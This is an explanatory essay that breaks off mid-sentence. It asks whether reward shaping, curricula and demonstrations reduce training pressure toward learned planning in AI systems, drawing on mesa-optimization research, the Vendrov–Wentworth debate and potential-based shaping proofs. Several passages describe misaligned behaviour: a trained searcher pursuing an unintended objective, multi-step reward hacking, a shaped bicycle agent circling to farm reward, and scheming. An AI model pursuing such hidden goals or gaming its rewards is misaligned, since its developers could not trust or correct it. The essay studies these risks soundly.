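# Do reward shaping, curricula and demonstrations remove the pressure on AI systems to learn to plan?

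## Background: long tasks, rare rewards and learned planning

Reinforcement learning trains computer systems by trial and error. A system acts, a numerical reward scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that it earns more reward on later attempts. DeepMind used it to train programs that play Atari games and Go, and AI companies now use it to train language models on mathematics and software engineering. Many such tasks take hundreds or thousands of steps, and the obvious reward comes only at the end, when the game is over or the finished program passes its tests.

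Some AI safety researchers argue that training on long tasks with rare rewards pushes a system toward planning, which means working out internally where its actions would lead before it takes one. But developers seldom train systems this way. They give smaller rewards along the way, start with easier versions of the task, supply examples of success or split the work into parts. It is much less obvious how this help affects the push toward planning.

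Suppose a player solves a small puzzle by moving up, down, left or right on a grid. Each attempt, called an episode, ends after 20 moves and gives a reward of 1 if the puzzle is solved and 0 otherwise. The policy is the function that turns what the player observes into an action. In modern systems it is a neural network, and it may be partly random, choosing "left" in some position seven times out of ten. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, so at the first move, a solution on the 20th is worth γ¹⁹, which is about 0.83 if γ is 0.99 but only about 0.14 if γ is 0.9. The horizon is the number of steps over which an action's consequences count toward reward. Here it is at most 20. If γ were 0, it would shrink to a single step, and the first 19 moves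 would get no credit for a solution on the 20th.

During training, a process called the base optimizer searches for a policy with a high expected return, which is the average return over many episodes. The base optimizer is usually gradient descent, which makes many small changes to the network's parameters, each in a direction that improves the score. The puzzle's reward is sparse, meaning it comes rarely, whereas a dense reward comes at many steps. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between learners that receive a reward for every step and learners that receive one number for the whole episode.

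### Search and learned heuristics

Two policies can solve the same puzzle in quite different ways. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable many moves before this becomes apparent. A policy that searches would represent several possible sequences of pushes, predict that one would leave a box stuck against a wall, and choose another. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) require a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions. Researchers also call this decision-time planning because it happens when the system acts.

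The alternative is a policy made of learned heuristics, which are input-to-action rules fixed during training that do not compare possible futures. An example is "Do not push a box into a corner unless the corner is a target." Such a rule can reflect a lot of foresight, but the foresight comes from training, during which boxes got stuck in corners, so the finished policy does not need to consider that outcome. Heuristics are enough for some tasks. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) observes that simple rules play tic-tac-toe perfectly, while the best chess and Go programs of the time combined learned heuristics with a hand-written tree search.

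We can't tell from good play alone which sort of policy produced it. Hubinger and colleagues argue that whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm inside it. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle very well, but it isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did all the searching. Bush and colleagues therefore looked for plans inside a Sokoban-playing network, and found evidence of them.

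A mesa-optimizer is a trained system that itself uses search to pursue its own objective. Hubinger and colleagues, who coined the term, call this the mesa-objective to distinguish it from the objective that the base optimizer used in training.

The distinction matters for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend, because the two objectives can differ without anyone noticing. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door in a maze, where every door in training happens to be red. During training, "reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore earn exactly the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the agent may navigate skilfully to the furniture. A heuristic policy could make the same mistake, but an agent that searches can also find new routes to the wrong goal in places where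 no trained rule applies. Hubinger and colleagues presented this as a possibility to investigate, and wrote in 2019 that the conditions under which training produces such systems were very poorly understood.

### The case for expecting search

The argument that training favours planning applies to tasks where reward comes only after many steps and situations vary too much for any set of fixed responses to cover them. In such tasks, a policy that predicts the consequences of its actions should earn more reward than one that does not, so training that selects for reward should favour it. Hubinger and colleagues support this with a simple model in which training must spread its tuning over every situation, while search at the moment of action can focus entirely on the current one.

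Whether a planner earns more reward than a policy that has memorised its moves depends largely on how much the task varies. If the layout of the 20-move puzzle never changes, a policy that has memorised the 20 moves earns the full reward, and search could not improve on it. A task's length alone therefore gives a planner no advantage in reward.

There is by now a mathematical result in the neighbourhood of the claim. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that receive a goal along with their observations. A goal may be a sequence of sub-goals ("first reach this state, then that one"), or a choice between such sequences, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. Suppose that for every goal up to depth n the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. Then its policy alone determines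 an estimate of how the environment responds to actions. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition that happens half the time and an agent with no shortfall (δ = 0), competence at depth 51 guarantees an estimate of the transition's probability within 0.1 of the truth. Guaranteeing an estimate within 0.01 requires depth 5,001. In the proof, an observer estimates the probability by offering the agent either-or goals and noting which alternative it pursues, since a competent agent must pursue the likelier one whenever the difference is large enough. Richens and colleagues prove that no informative estimate of this kind exists for agents that are competent only at goals decided by the next state.

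*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that randomise, provided δ is below one half, and to environments the agent only partly observes. In one example, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with five positions. A move left works with probability p_L and a move right with probability p_R. A failed move leaves the agent where it was, and a further outward move from either end returns it to the middle. The goal is to reach an end and then be back in the middle on the next move. Always going left succeeds with probability p_L and always going right with probability p_R, so if the agent takes the better side, an observer can tell from its policy which move is more reliable.

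But "always go left" is a fixed rule that encodes a fact about the corridor without comparing any options. The theorems are about the information that a competent policy must contain, and a policy can contain a predictive model in this sense without using it to search when it acts. Inferring that the policy does search requires the further premise that, when tasks are varied enough, a policy that computes its answers is easier or takes fewer resources to train than one that stores them all. That premise is plausible, but these proofs do not establish it.

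### Why developers seldom rely on the final reward alone

The first obstacle is that the reward may never come. Suppose that exactly one sequence of 20 moves solves the puzzle. With four choices at each step there are 4²⁰ sequences, so a policy that moves at random succeeds about once in 1.1 trillion episodes. At a million episodes a second, the first success would take nearly 13 days on average. For a 40-move solution it would take about 38 billion years. A single solution is the worst case, and most real tasks are easier, but this exponential growth is why an untrained network rarely succeeds at a long task with a reward only at the end. Until the first success, every episode earns 0, so the reward doesn't distinguish promising attempts from hopeless ones.

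Even when an attempt succeeds, it is hard to tell which moves deserve the credit. This is called the credit-assignment problem. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that, in the policy-gradient methods developers use for language models, each update multiplies the direction in parameter space that makes an action more likely by a number that scores how good the action was. If the only score is the final result, every action in the episode is multiplied by the same number, so a blunder in a winning attempt gets the same score as the decisive move. Only averaging over many episodes can separate the two.

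The number of episodes needed to learn from outcomes alone depends on the task. Chen and colleagues prove that an algorithm can do it in a number of episodes that grows only with the cube of the episode's length, given suitable assumptions about the functions it learns with and moderate coverability, a measure of how widely spread the situations reached by different policies are. If every sequence of moves in the puzzle leads to a different position, coverability can be as large as 4²⁰, and the guarantee is of little use. Long episodes are not the only source of difficulty, since Chen and colleagues also construct a two-step task in which learning from per-step rewards is easy but learning from outcomes takes a number of episodes exponential in the complexity of the reward.

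The same difficulty shows up as a shortage of information. A pass-or-fail reward with success probability p conveys, on average,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per episode. The maximum is 1 bit, at p = 0.5. As *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) calculates, a success rate of two in eight gives about 0.81 bits and one in eight about 0.54. The fall is gentle at first and then very steep: random play on the 20-move puzzle yields about 0.00000000004 bits per episode, while the solution, at 2 bits for each choice among four moves, takes 40 bits to write down.

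The philosopher Toby Ord applied this reasoning to current language models in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Each token can convey up to 16 bits at the start and, on Ord's estimate, about 3 bits for most of the process. A reinforcement-learning episode in which the model reasons for more than 10,000 tokens before a pass-or-fail verdict provides less than 0.0001 bits per token. A task that takes a million tokens provides less than a millionth of a bit per token. Since generating and learning from a token takes roughly the same computation in both cases, outcome-only training on the longest tasks can provide roughly a millionth as much information per unit of compute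 as pretraining.

Ord notes that these figures are upper limits, since a model may learn less than the signal contains. He adds that a graded score can carry more than one bit, and that a bit about success at the task may be more useful than a bit about the wording of a forum comment. One experiment is consistent with the low figures. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes training a language model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which provides at most 320,000 bits. Adjusting a small add-on of 3 million parameters worked as well as adjusting all 8 billion parameters of the model. This would be expected if the model had little to store, but the experiment does not measure how much it learned.

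Yet outcome-only training of language models works, sometimes within tens of updates. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, suggests that this is because the few bits such training provides all concern success at the task, whereas most of what pretraining conveys is irrelevant to it. By this explanation, those bits are enough only if the model is already close to the behaviour that earns the reward, and it gets there by pretraining on human text and further training on material that resembles the task. Without a reasonable initial success rate, almost no attempt succeeds and the model has almost no signal to learn from. The successes of outcome-only training therefore come from models that had already learned a great deal by imitation, not from blank networks given a long task and only a reward at the end.

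Developers have four main ways to make long tasks with rare rewards easier to learn. Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards, such as a small reward for each box that reaches a target. A curriculum arranges tasks, starting points, horizons or rewards from easier to harder during training. Imitation learning trains the policy to reproduce the actions in demonstrations by people or other programs. Task decomposition splits a long task into shorter ones that developers can train, assign or judge separately.

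In the 20-move puzzle, a reward for reaching the right halfway position cuts the expected number of random attempts from 1.1 trillion to about 2 million, provided that the learner retains the first half once it has found it. A single demonstration supplies all 40 bits of the solution at once. But training that reaches a competent policy faster may also produce a different kind of policy. The case for expecting search depends on the assumption that the learner has to discover for itself how early actions affect a distant reward. With help, a policy that never looks ahead might do just as well, which would remove the pressure toward search. That pressure might return as soon as the help stops and the full task begins. The search might also still take place, but be done by whoever designed the rewards, produced the demonstrations or divided up the work. Or the help might let gradient descent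 find a searching policy that unaided training would never have reached.

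## What selection pressure toward search is, and how it could be reduced

Selection pressure toward search is the training advantage that a searching policy has over the best policy without search that gradient descent can reach. If a searching policy solves 95% of the training puzzles, the pressure is strong when the best learned heuristics solve 40%, but very weak when they solve 94%. A reward for each box on its target could therefore lower the pressure by improving the heuristics, even if search works as well as before.

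The gap depends partly on what the best policies have to compute, which is very little if the layout never changes. It also depends on which changes raise the score during training. Gradient descent works from the effects of slight changes to the current network, not from a comparison of finished policies, so a slightly better prediction of where a push will lead is reinforced only if it raises the score almost immediately. The searching policy also has to be reachable. For a method that proceeds by small local improvements, Hubinger and colleagues take this to mean that there is a path to the policy along which performance rises at nearly every step. They warn that search may fail this condition, since much of the algorithm might have to be in place before any of it helps.

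A contrived game shows that training can fail to produce search even when the best policies require it. A player starts with a random string of letters and adds an A or a B on each of ten turns. After each turn, a cryptographic hash function scrambles the string into a new one, and the player wins if the first binary digit of the last string is 1. Nobody knows how to predict the output of a good hash function except by calculating it, so rules learned from experience would win about half the time. A policy that could calculate the hash would need to look only three moves ahead to win about 255 games in 256, so the best policies clearly have to search. But a network that gets nine-tenths of the hash calculation right does no better than guessing, so gradients don't reward partial progress and training would almost certainly never reach those policies.

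Help during training can change some of these factors without changing others. Potential-based shaping adds to the reward the discounted change in a score assigned to each state. This doesn't change which policies are best, so it can affect search only by changing the path that training takes. Withholding help doesn't guarantee pressure toward search either. While every episode of the 20-move puzzle earns 0, slightly better lookahead earns no extra reward, so nothing pushes the network toward planning at the start of training, even if a planner would have an advantage by the end.

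### A model of when search pays

Hubinger and colleagues compare tuning with search in a simple model that measures optimization power in bits. Each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Guaranteeing a given level of performance takes some minimum number of bits. Training can supply these bits by tuning the policy's responses in advance, or the policy can supply them by searching when it acts.

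Let N be the number of different situations in the environment, each of which requires a completely different policy. Let P be the number of bits that the base optimizer supplies over the whole of training, which should be roughly proportional to the number of training steps. Let x be the number of bits of search that the trained policy performs in each situation, and f(x) the number of bits that training must spend to produce a policy capable of that much search. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuning, which training has to spread over all N situations, while all x bits of search go into the current one. If training selects the amount of search that gives each situation the most bits in total, that amount is

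x* = argmax over x of [ (P − f(x)) / N + x ],

where "argmax" means the value of x that makes the expression largest, and f(x) cannot exceed P.

Hubinger and colleagues leave f unspecified. Suppose, for illustration, that f(x) = x², so that twice as much search takes four times as much optimization to build, and that N = 20. Adding search then increases the total bits per situation until x reaches 10. With P = 1,000, a policy without search gets 1,000/20 = 50 bits per situation, and a policy with 10 bits of search gets (1,000 − 100)/20 + 10 = 55. With P = 10,000, the figures are 500 and 505. The best amount of search is still 10 bits and it still adds 5 bits per situation, but that is now a 1% improvement instead of 10%.

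Intermediate rewards plausibly act like a larger P, since they let the learner extract more from each episode. If so, better supervision makes search proportionally less important without changing how much the best policy searches. But the proportion may not be what counts, since five bits narrow the remaining policies by a factor of 32 in both cases, and the model does not specify how bits translate into reward.

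Help could also change the other quantities. If a curriculum made search half as expensive to build, the best amount would double. If developers split a task so that each trained part met only 10 situations, it would halve. The same illustration gives these results:

| Case | P | N | f(x) | Best x | Bits per situation without search | Bits with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 20 | x² | 10 | 50 | 55 |
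| More effective training | 10,000 | 20 | x² | 10 | 500 | 505 |
| Search cheaper to build | 1,000 | 20 | x²/2 | 20 | 50 | 60 |
| Fewer situations | 1,000 | 10 | x² | 5 | 100 | 102.5 |
| Very little training | 50 | 20 | x² | 7.1 | 2.5 | 7.1 |

The last row shows that better supervision can strengthen the case for search. With 50 bits, training falls short of the 100 that ten bits of search would require. Every improvement in training between P = 50 and P = 100 raises the best amount of search, which levels off beyond that.

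The formula does not include the horizon, so a puzzle of 20 moves and one of 2,000 have the same x* if P, N and f are the same. Length can matter indirectly. A long task may branch into more situations, which would raise N, but looking further ahead may also be harder to learn, which would raise f and have the opposite effect. Hubinger and colleagues attribute the value of search in Go and chess to the diverse, branching nature of these games. In the model, too, long tasks favour planners only if those tasks are also varied.

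Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and list several of its simplifications. N is vague, because when an environment has the same broad features everywhere but random details, the number of "different situations" depends on the level of detail at which one counts. The model treats the cost of building search as independent of N. It sets no upper limit on x, although a real network can do only so much computation before it must act. It also adds bits from training to bits from search as if they were interchangeable, which seems doubtful when the policy's predictions are poor and search leads it confidently to the wrong move.

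For the question of help in training, though, the most serious omission is reachability, because the formula picks out the best x directly and gradient descent cannot. Suppose that in the starting case any search at all required a fixed 40 bits of machinery, such as a way to represent positions that have not yet occurred. The best searching policy would still score higher, with 53 bits against 50 without search. But a network that had built the machinery and not yet begun to use it would score only 48, so a training method that follows local improvements might stay at 50 indefinitely. Hubinger and colleagues expect larger networks, and networks that can store intermediate results between steps, to reach search more easily. Training that builds the missing machinery for some other reason would also make search easier to reach.

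### Two jobs of looking ahead

The training algorithm assigns credit for a reward after the episode, or at least after the action, but the policy has to choose an action before any reward for it has arrived. People who say that dense rewards make planning unnecessary sometimes confuse these two jobs.

Suppose a push on move 3 traps a box and makes the puzzle unsolvable. If the only reward comes at the end, the failure shows up 17 moves later, and the learner needs many episodes to trace it back to that push. If the developer adds a penalty of 1 whenever a box gets permanently stuck, the penalty comes right after move 3 and marks it as the mistake. On a new layout, however, the penalty still comes only after a bad push, so the policy needs some computation of its own to get from the picture of the grid to "don't push."

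The difficulty of that computation depends on the trap. If the box would end up in a corner, the learned rule about corners is enough. If it would end up in an open space where another box later blocks the only way out, the right answer depends on how several future pushes interact. The penalty still gives the learner the answer for every layout in training, but it doesn't provide a method for working out the answer in new layouts. The network may end up with thousands of partial rules or with something that simulates the pushes, and the dispute over dense feedback is mainly about which of these it will learn.

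Shortening the training horizon to a single step may not remove the pressure toward search. Filan (2025) interviewed David Lindner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, about a method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns reward through a chain of actions that its developers did not intend. Training optimizes each action only for a person's judgment of whether it is good, but the person can consider where the action will lead. The system therefore has no incentive to set up rewards for itself on later steps. But approval still depends on an action's consequences, and if those are hard to recognise from the current situation, calculating them might be the best way to predict what the person will approve.

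### Removal, delay, relocation and acceleration

Help could affect learned search in four ways, each of which would leave different evidence. If help removes the pressure to search, a policy that doesn't search ends up doing as well on the full task as any searching policy that training could have found. Evidence of this would be a network that handles new layouts as well as comparable searching networks do, shows no plans under tests that detect them in those networks, and develops none when training continues without the help.

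If the help only delays planning, a researcher would expect no plans at first and a plateau in performance when the intermediate rewards stop. Performance would then improve further as plans appear, provided training continues. If the help stops only when the developer deploys the system, no base optimizer is left to select for search, and the policy will do badly wherever its heuristics fail.

In relocation, a designer, a demonstrator or a separate program does the lookahead. A researcher can detect this by making the source of help look less far ahead and training again. If the developer of a Sokoban reward can see only two pushes ahead, and the new policy falls into traps that take three, the developer was supplying the foresight. Relocation is often how removal happens, so a finding that the policy does not search is compatible with both. The difference matters when the task changes,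 because someone then has to search again.

Help might also accelerate learning to search, by getting the network through the stage of training when partly learned search doesn't yet improve its performance. With intermediate rewards or easier tasks, the network might learn to search sooner than it would have alone, or learn to search when it otherwise never would have. The evidence would be plans that appear earlier in assisted runs than in unassisted runs of the same length and network size, or only in assisted runs.

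The same training run can seem to delay or speed up learning to plan, depending on the comparison. A network that follows rules for the first half of a curriculum and plans in the second half has learned to plan late in its training. But if an unassisted network never solves the puzzle, the network with the curriculum has also learned to plan earlier than it would have without help. Judging the effect of the curriculum therefore requires an unassisted run for comparison, though on the hardest tasks that run may score only zeros.

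All four tests assume that researchers can recognise search. *Searching for Search* (2022) casts doubt on this, arguing that the space of search algorithms is much larger and more flexible than the familiar examples suggest, and that researchers have very little idea which algorithms to expect in neural networks. A negative finding may therefore mean only that the test looked for the wrong kind of plan, though a positive one can be convincing, particularly if altering the plan inside the network changes the network's behaviour.

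### The argument for removal

The case that help removes the pressure can be put in four premises:

1. With frequent feedback, a policy can earn nearly all the available reward by choosing well over the next few steps.
2. Learned heuristics can choose well over a few steps in nearly all the situations that training presents.
3. Search uses computation and memory that the network could otherwise spend on better heuristics.
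4. Gradient descent has no other bias toward search that would make up for this cost.

If all four are true, a policy that searches has little or no training advantage over the best reachable policy that doesn't.

A Minecraft-playing system from OpenAI illustrates the first premise. According to the 2023 blog post *When Will AIs Develop Long-Term Planning?*, the system could craft a diamond pickaxe about as well as people can, a task that typically takes human experts 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. But the task requires collecting 11 other items in order, and OpenAI appears to have rewarded the system for each of them. The post argues that at any stage of training, the system was only learning how to get one new item at the end of a familiar sequence. The system may therefore have solved 12 much shorter problems instead of planning 24,000 actions ahead.

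Minecraft items come in a fixed order, and collecting one rarely makes the next harder to get. In Sokoban, a policy that pushes the nearest box onto the nearest target earns an intermediate reward but may leave the other three boxes unable to reach a target. When earning early rewards can prevent later ones, earning all of them takes the foresight that the rewards were supposed to replace. The developer can improve the reward by also accounting for whether the remaining boxes can still reach their targets. This partly answers the objection, but a reward that is right about every position is as hard to write as a solution to the puzzle, so the first premise is safest for tasks where somebody has already done the search.

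The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which is also the easiest to overstate. That premise plainly fails in the hash game. In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, Vendrov argued for most of this position but made an exception for domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes, where search may use few extra resources because no shortcuts exist. He argued that other domains do have regularities. In the discussion below the post, he cited AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, as a superhuman player in a very complex domain that is probably not evaluating many possibilities before it acts. This is a reasonable guess, but he based it on the kind of program AlphaStar is, not on an examination of its network.

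Vendrov's main contribution concerns the third premise. A human programmer looks for a short program that solves a problem, and with unlimited computing time that is usually some form of search. He observes that a neural network instead has a fixed computing budget, such as 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Evaluating each candidate action uses resources that could have gone into a better direct response, so he thinks the network will probably learn a diffuse bundle of heuristics.

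John Wentworth objected that this describes inefficient search. *What's General-Purpose Search* (johnswentworth, 2022) gives the example of someone planning a trip to the grocery store. A full calendar rules out most times, so the person first finds a free slot and then picks a shop near wherever they will be, rather than listing complete trips and comparing them. This is problem relaxation, which means solving an easier version of the problem, with most of its constraints left out, and using the answer to guide the full solution. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which shows which corridors to try first. Such shortcuts depend on the environment but not much on the goal, so a network could learn them once and use them for many goals.

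Vendrov and Wentworth disagreed partly about what "search" means. Vendrov calls a process search if it evaluates a number of candidates and returns the best. Wentworth counts anything that takes a goal from a broad class and returns a plan for it as general-purpose search. Oliver Sourbut, commenting on Wentworth's post, thought this too broad because it seems to include formulas that directly produce the best answer to a whole class of problems. Decision-time planning falls between the two definitions. A policy that compares three routes by where they lead is planning, even though Vendrov has far more candidates in mind. A formula that outputs a route without representing any consequences is not planning.

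The disagreement was partly verbal, but Vendrov also changed his mind on a point of substance. In the comments on Wentworth's post, he accepted that general methods for producing heuristics are a strong reason to expect networks to contain something like A*, a standard route-finding algorithm that uses estimates of remaining distance to choose which partial routes to extend. Wentworth had also argued that search is useful for its own subproblems, since a route from Los Angeles to Seattle contains a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, and one search procedure can find both. Vendrov replied that this helps only networks that can apply the same machinery repeatedly, which the transformer, the usual design for language models, does not do within a single pass. But a language model that writes out its reasoning runs the network again for every token, so it is no longer limited to 50 sequential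 steps. The third premise still shows that search requires computation, but no longer that it requires too much.

The fourth premise concerns a separate argument for search, based on its compactness. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a single long and complicated maze. A list of every turn would be long, while a procedure that solves any maze can be quite short. If training favours short programs, it may therefore produce a general maze-solver even though it only ever presents one maze. The argument for removal needs this premise because training could otherwise favour search for its compactness, even where search has no advantage in reward.

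Vendrov argues that gradient descent does not strongly favour short programs. He says evolution did, because the genome is far too small to specify every connection in the brain, but current networks face no similar limit because they have more parameters than they need. He believes training instead favours networks whose parameters are small in magnitude. Wentworth replied that a policy which needs fewer parameters leaves the others free to vary, so it occupies more of the space of possible networks and gradient descent is more likely to find it. Vendrov countered that, if this were so, large language models could be shrunk by a factor of 10 to 100, whereas in practice their performance dropped sharply after a factor of about two. In the same discussion, Lucius Bushnaq reported unfinished mathematics suggesting that favouring short programs and favouring small parameters may be roughly equivalent,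 and Vendrov agreed that this would settle the question for him if it held up.

Hubinger and colleagues are closer to Vendrov here than the exchange suggests. They also expect a preference for fast programs to work against search, because it favours doing the work in advance, and a preference for short programs to work in favour of search. How strong each preference is in practice remains an open question. Neither depends on whether rewards are dense or sparse, so if a preference for short programs does favour search, intermediate rewards will not remove that part of the pressure.

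### The argument for delay

Someone who thinks that help merely postpones the pressure needs these premises:

1. Training eventually includes the full task without the help.
2. The heuristics that the policy learned with help fall well short on the full task.
3. Search would make up a substantial part of the shortfall.
4. Gradient descent can get from the heuristic policy to one that searches.

The first premise is about what developers choose to do. In his report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether they need to train models to pursue long-term goals at all, and notes that they could do so through long episodes or through short ones designed to induce long-term optimization. They might do neither. Hubinger and colleagues suggest keeping tasks narrow and building many specialised AI services, which together could match the abilities of one general system. If that stays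 competitive, developers never have to stop guiding training with shaped rewards, curricula or demonstrations. But somebody must know what a good intermediate step looks like. For a task that no person can yet do, such as proving an open conjecture, a developer may be able to check the result but not grade the steps, and then outcome-based training on the whole task becomes tempting again.

Thane Ruthenis defended the second premise in a comment that Wentworth called very good and important. Ruthenis argues that agents in the real world keep meeting new circumstances for which they cannot have memorised even a nearly correct response. Where failure is fatal, this creates direct pressure toward general problem-solving, and Ruthenis thinks developers already create something similar by not repeating training examples. But a new problem need not require a new kind of response. Wentworth describes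 heuristics that work for many goals in one environment, which implies that a policy could carry a good deal of competence from the assisted task to the full one.

*When Will AIs Develop Long-Term Planning?* finds few species that do anything requiring planning more than a few days in advance. The main exceptions, such as beavers building dams and squirrels storing food, are probably specialised instincts that the animals can't adapt to novel tasks. So animals can complete months-long projects without general planning, which is evidence against the idea that a long horizon by itself demands search. But these instincts work because winter comes every year. Similarly, when shaping, curricula or demonstrations are removed, the drop in a policy's performance should depend much more on how different the full task is from what it practised than on how long the task is.

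The forum post *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, which bears on the third premise, argues that AI systems need to be "robustly pursuing some targets" to do well on long tasks, though not necessarily the targets their developers intended. Here "wanting" means only that a system keeps steering toward some outcome when obstacles come up. This does not always require search. A thermostat, for example, compares the actual temperature with the desired one and turns the heating on or off. Vendrov allows that gradient descent may produce this kind of control, even in elaborate hierarchies, and argues only against the evaluation of many candidates.

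Control works for a thermostat because the difference in temperature always indicates the right action. Many long tasks have no such signal. In Sokoban, a box may have to move away from its target to get around a wall, so a policy that always reduces the distance will fail. One could train a network to estimate the number of pushes remaining and have the controller choose moves that lower the estimate. This might work without any search in familiar layouts. But if the network can produce the estimate for an unfamiliar layout only by tracing possible pushes, the controller contains search. The third premise is therefore plausible for tasks with detours and irreversible mistakes, but weak for tasks in which progress is easy to see.

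The remaining factor is reachability, where the argument for delay is most open to challenge. A policy that already solves 94% of puzzles with heuristics gains little from the first fragments of search, and the change might disrupt heuristics that were working. *When Will AIs Develop Long-Term Planning?* infers that planning is relatively hard to find from how long evolution took to produce it in humans, and attributes the difficulty to learning causal models general enough for many scenarios. Its author leaned toward expecting a considerable period in which AI systems have mostly human-level abilities but remain too short-sighted for rogue AI to be a major problem. But evolution is a loose guide to gradient descent, because it had no intermediate rewards for planning and no demonstrations to copy, and developers can supply both.

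Wentworth's view of heuristics suggests a different outcome. He thinks a system might gain general capability rapidly once it acquires general-purpose search, especially if it has already learned many general-purpose heuristics. If so, search can use the heuristics from assisted training, and the network may need only a way to apply them to positions it has not reached yet. The benefit therefore depends on which heuristics the training produces. A network that has learned to judge whether a position is still solvable has one half of a planner and would gain the other by learning to predict the position after a push, while a network that has learned only which way to push in each familiar layout would still have to learn both.

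## Reward shaping: the same best policy with less lookahead for the learner

Intermediate rewards can help a learner find the best policy, but they can also change which policy is best. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a system to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. According to Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they at first rewarded the system for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The bicycle circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost none on the rest.

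Klassen reduces the problem to a short path on which every move gives a reward of -1 and reaching the goal gives 100. If a developer adds 3 for each move towards the goal, a move forward gives 2 and a move back still gives -1. Going back and forth therefore gains 1 per round trip, and with no discounting or time limit it eventually gains more than reaching the goal. It also takes no foresight, so a badly chosen reward can remove the pressure to learn to plan by replacing the task with an easier one. It is harder to say whether intermediate rewards can remove that pressure from the original task. It helps to start with rewards that provably don't change the best policy.

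### Rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a general form for such rewards. The developer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. Whenever the system moves from s to s′, the developer adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the ordinary reward. This is potential-based shaping. On Klassen's path, with no discounting, the potential could rise by 3 with each step towards the goal. A step forward would still gain 3, but a step back would lose 3, and a round trip would cost 2 instead of earning 1.

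A short sum shows why this works in general. If an episode passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the added rewards and their discounts come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential in between cancels because it is added once and subtracted once. If the potential is 0 when the episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which the system's actions can't affect. Shaping therefore shifts the expected return of every policy from s₀ by the same amount, so the best policies stay the best.

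The condition about the end of the episode matters in the 20-move puzzle because time can run out in any position. If the developer forgets to set the final potential to 0, a policy can earn extra reward by finishing with boxes near their targets, even if it has already made the puzzle unsolvable.

The sum is the same for all policies, not only the best ones. Suppose a searching policy has an average return of 0.95 without shaping and the best heuristic policy has 0.40. Shaping with any potential leaves the difference between them at 0.55. Potential-based shaping can therefore reduce the pressure toward search only by changing which policies training reaches.

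Ng and colleagues also proved that this form is necessary in a limited sense. Unless the developer knows something more about the environment, any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, may make a worse policy come out best. A developer who does know the environment has more freedom, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. For instance, a one-off penalty for trapping a box in Sokoban is not potential-based, because later shaping rewards would cancel a potential-based penalty by the end of the episode. But in a solvable puzzle where a trapped box always means failure, the one-off penalty leaves the best policies unchanged.

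### Shaping as a first guess

The invariance theorem does not establish whether shaping speeds up learning. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) helps with this question. Its proof concerns Q-learning, which keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of the return that follows each action in each state. After a move, the learner adds the reward to γ times the highest Q-value in the new state, subtracts the old estimate, and adds a fraction of the difference to the old estimate.

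Wiewiora compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that doesn't, but whose initial Q-values in each state s are higher than the first learner's by Φ(s). Given the same experiences, both make identical corrections at every step, because the term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) enters the first learner's calculation through the reward and the second's through its Q-values. Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, adding it doesn't affect which action has the highest Q-value. Both learners therefore choose actions with the same probabilities under all the usual rules for choosing actions.

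For such learners, potential-based shaping amounts to an initial guess about how good each state is, and a bad guess can slow learning. Wiewiora notes that in goal-reaching tasks, initial values that are too low can make the time to first reach the goal exponential in the number of states and actions. In deterministic environments, values that are too high keep that time polynomial. The proof is for tables of Q-values, and a neural network has no equally simple way to set the initial values.

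### The potential that solves the task

The best guess is the correct answer. Let V*(s) be the expected return from state s under a best policy, and let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a first and acting optimally afterwards. V*(s) is then the largest of the Q*(s, a). If the developer sets Φ = V*, the expected immediate reward for action a becomes

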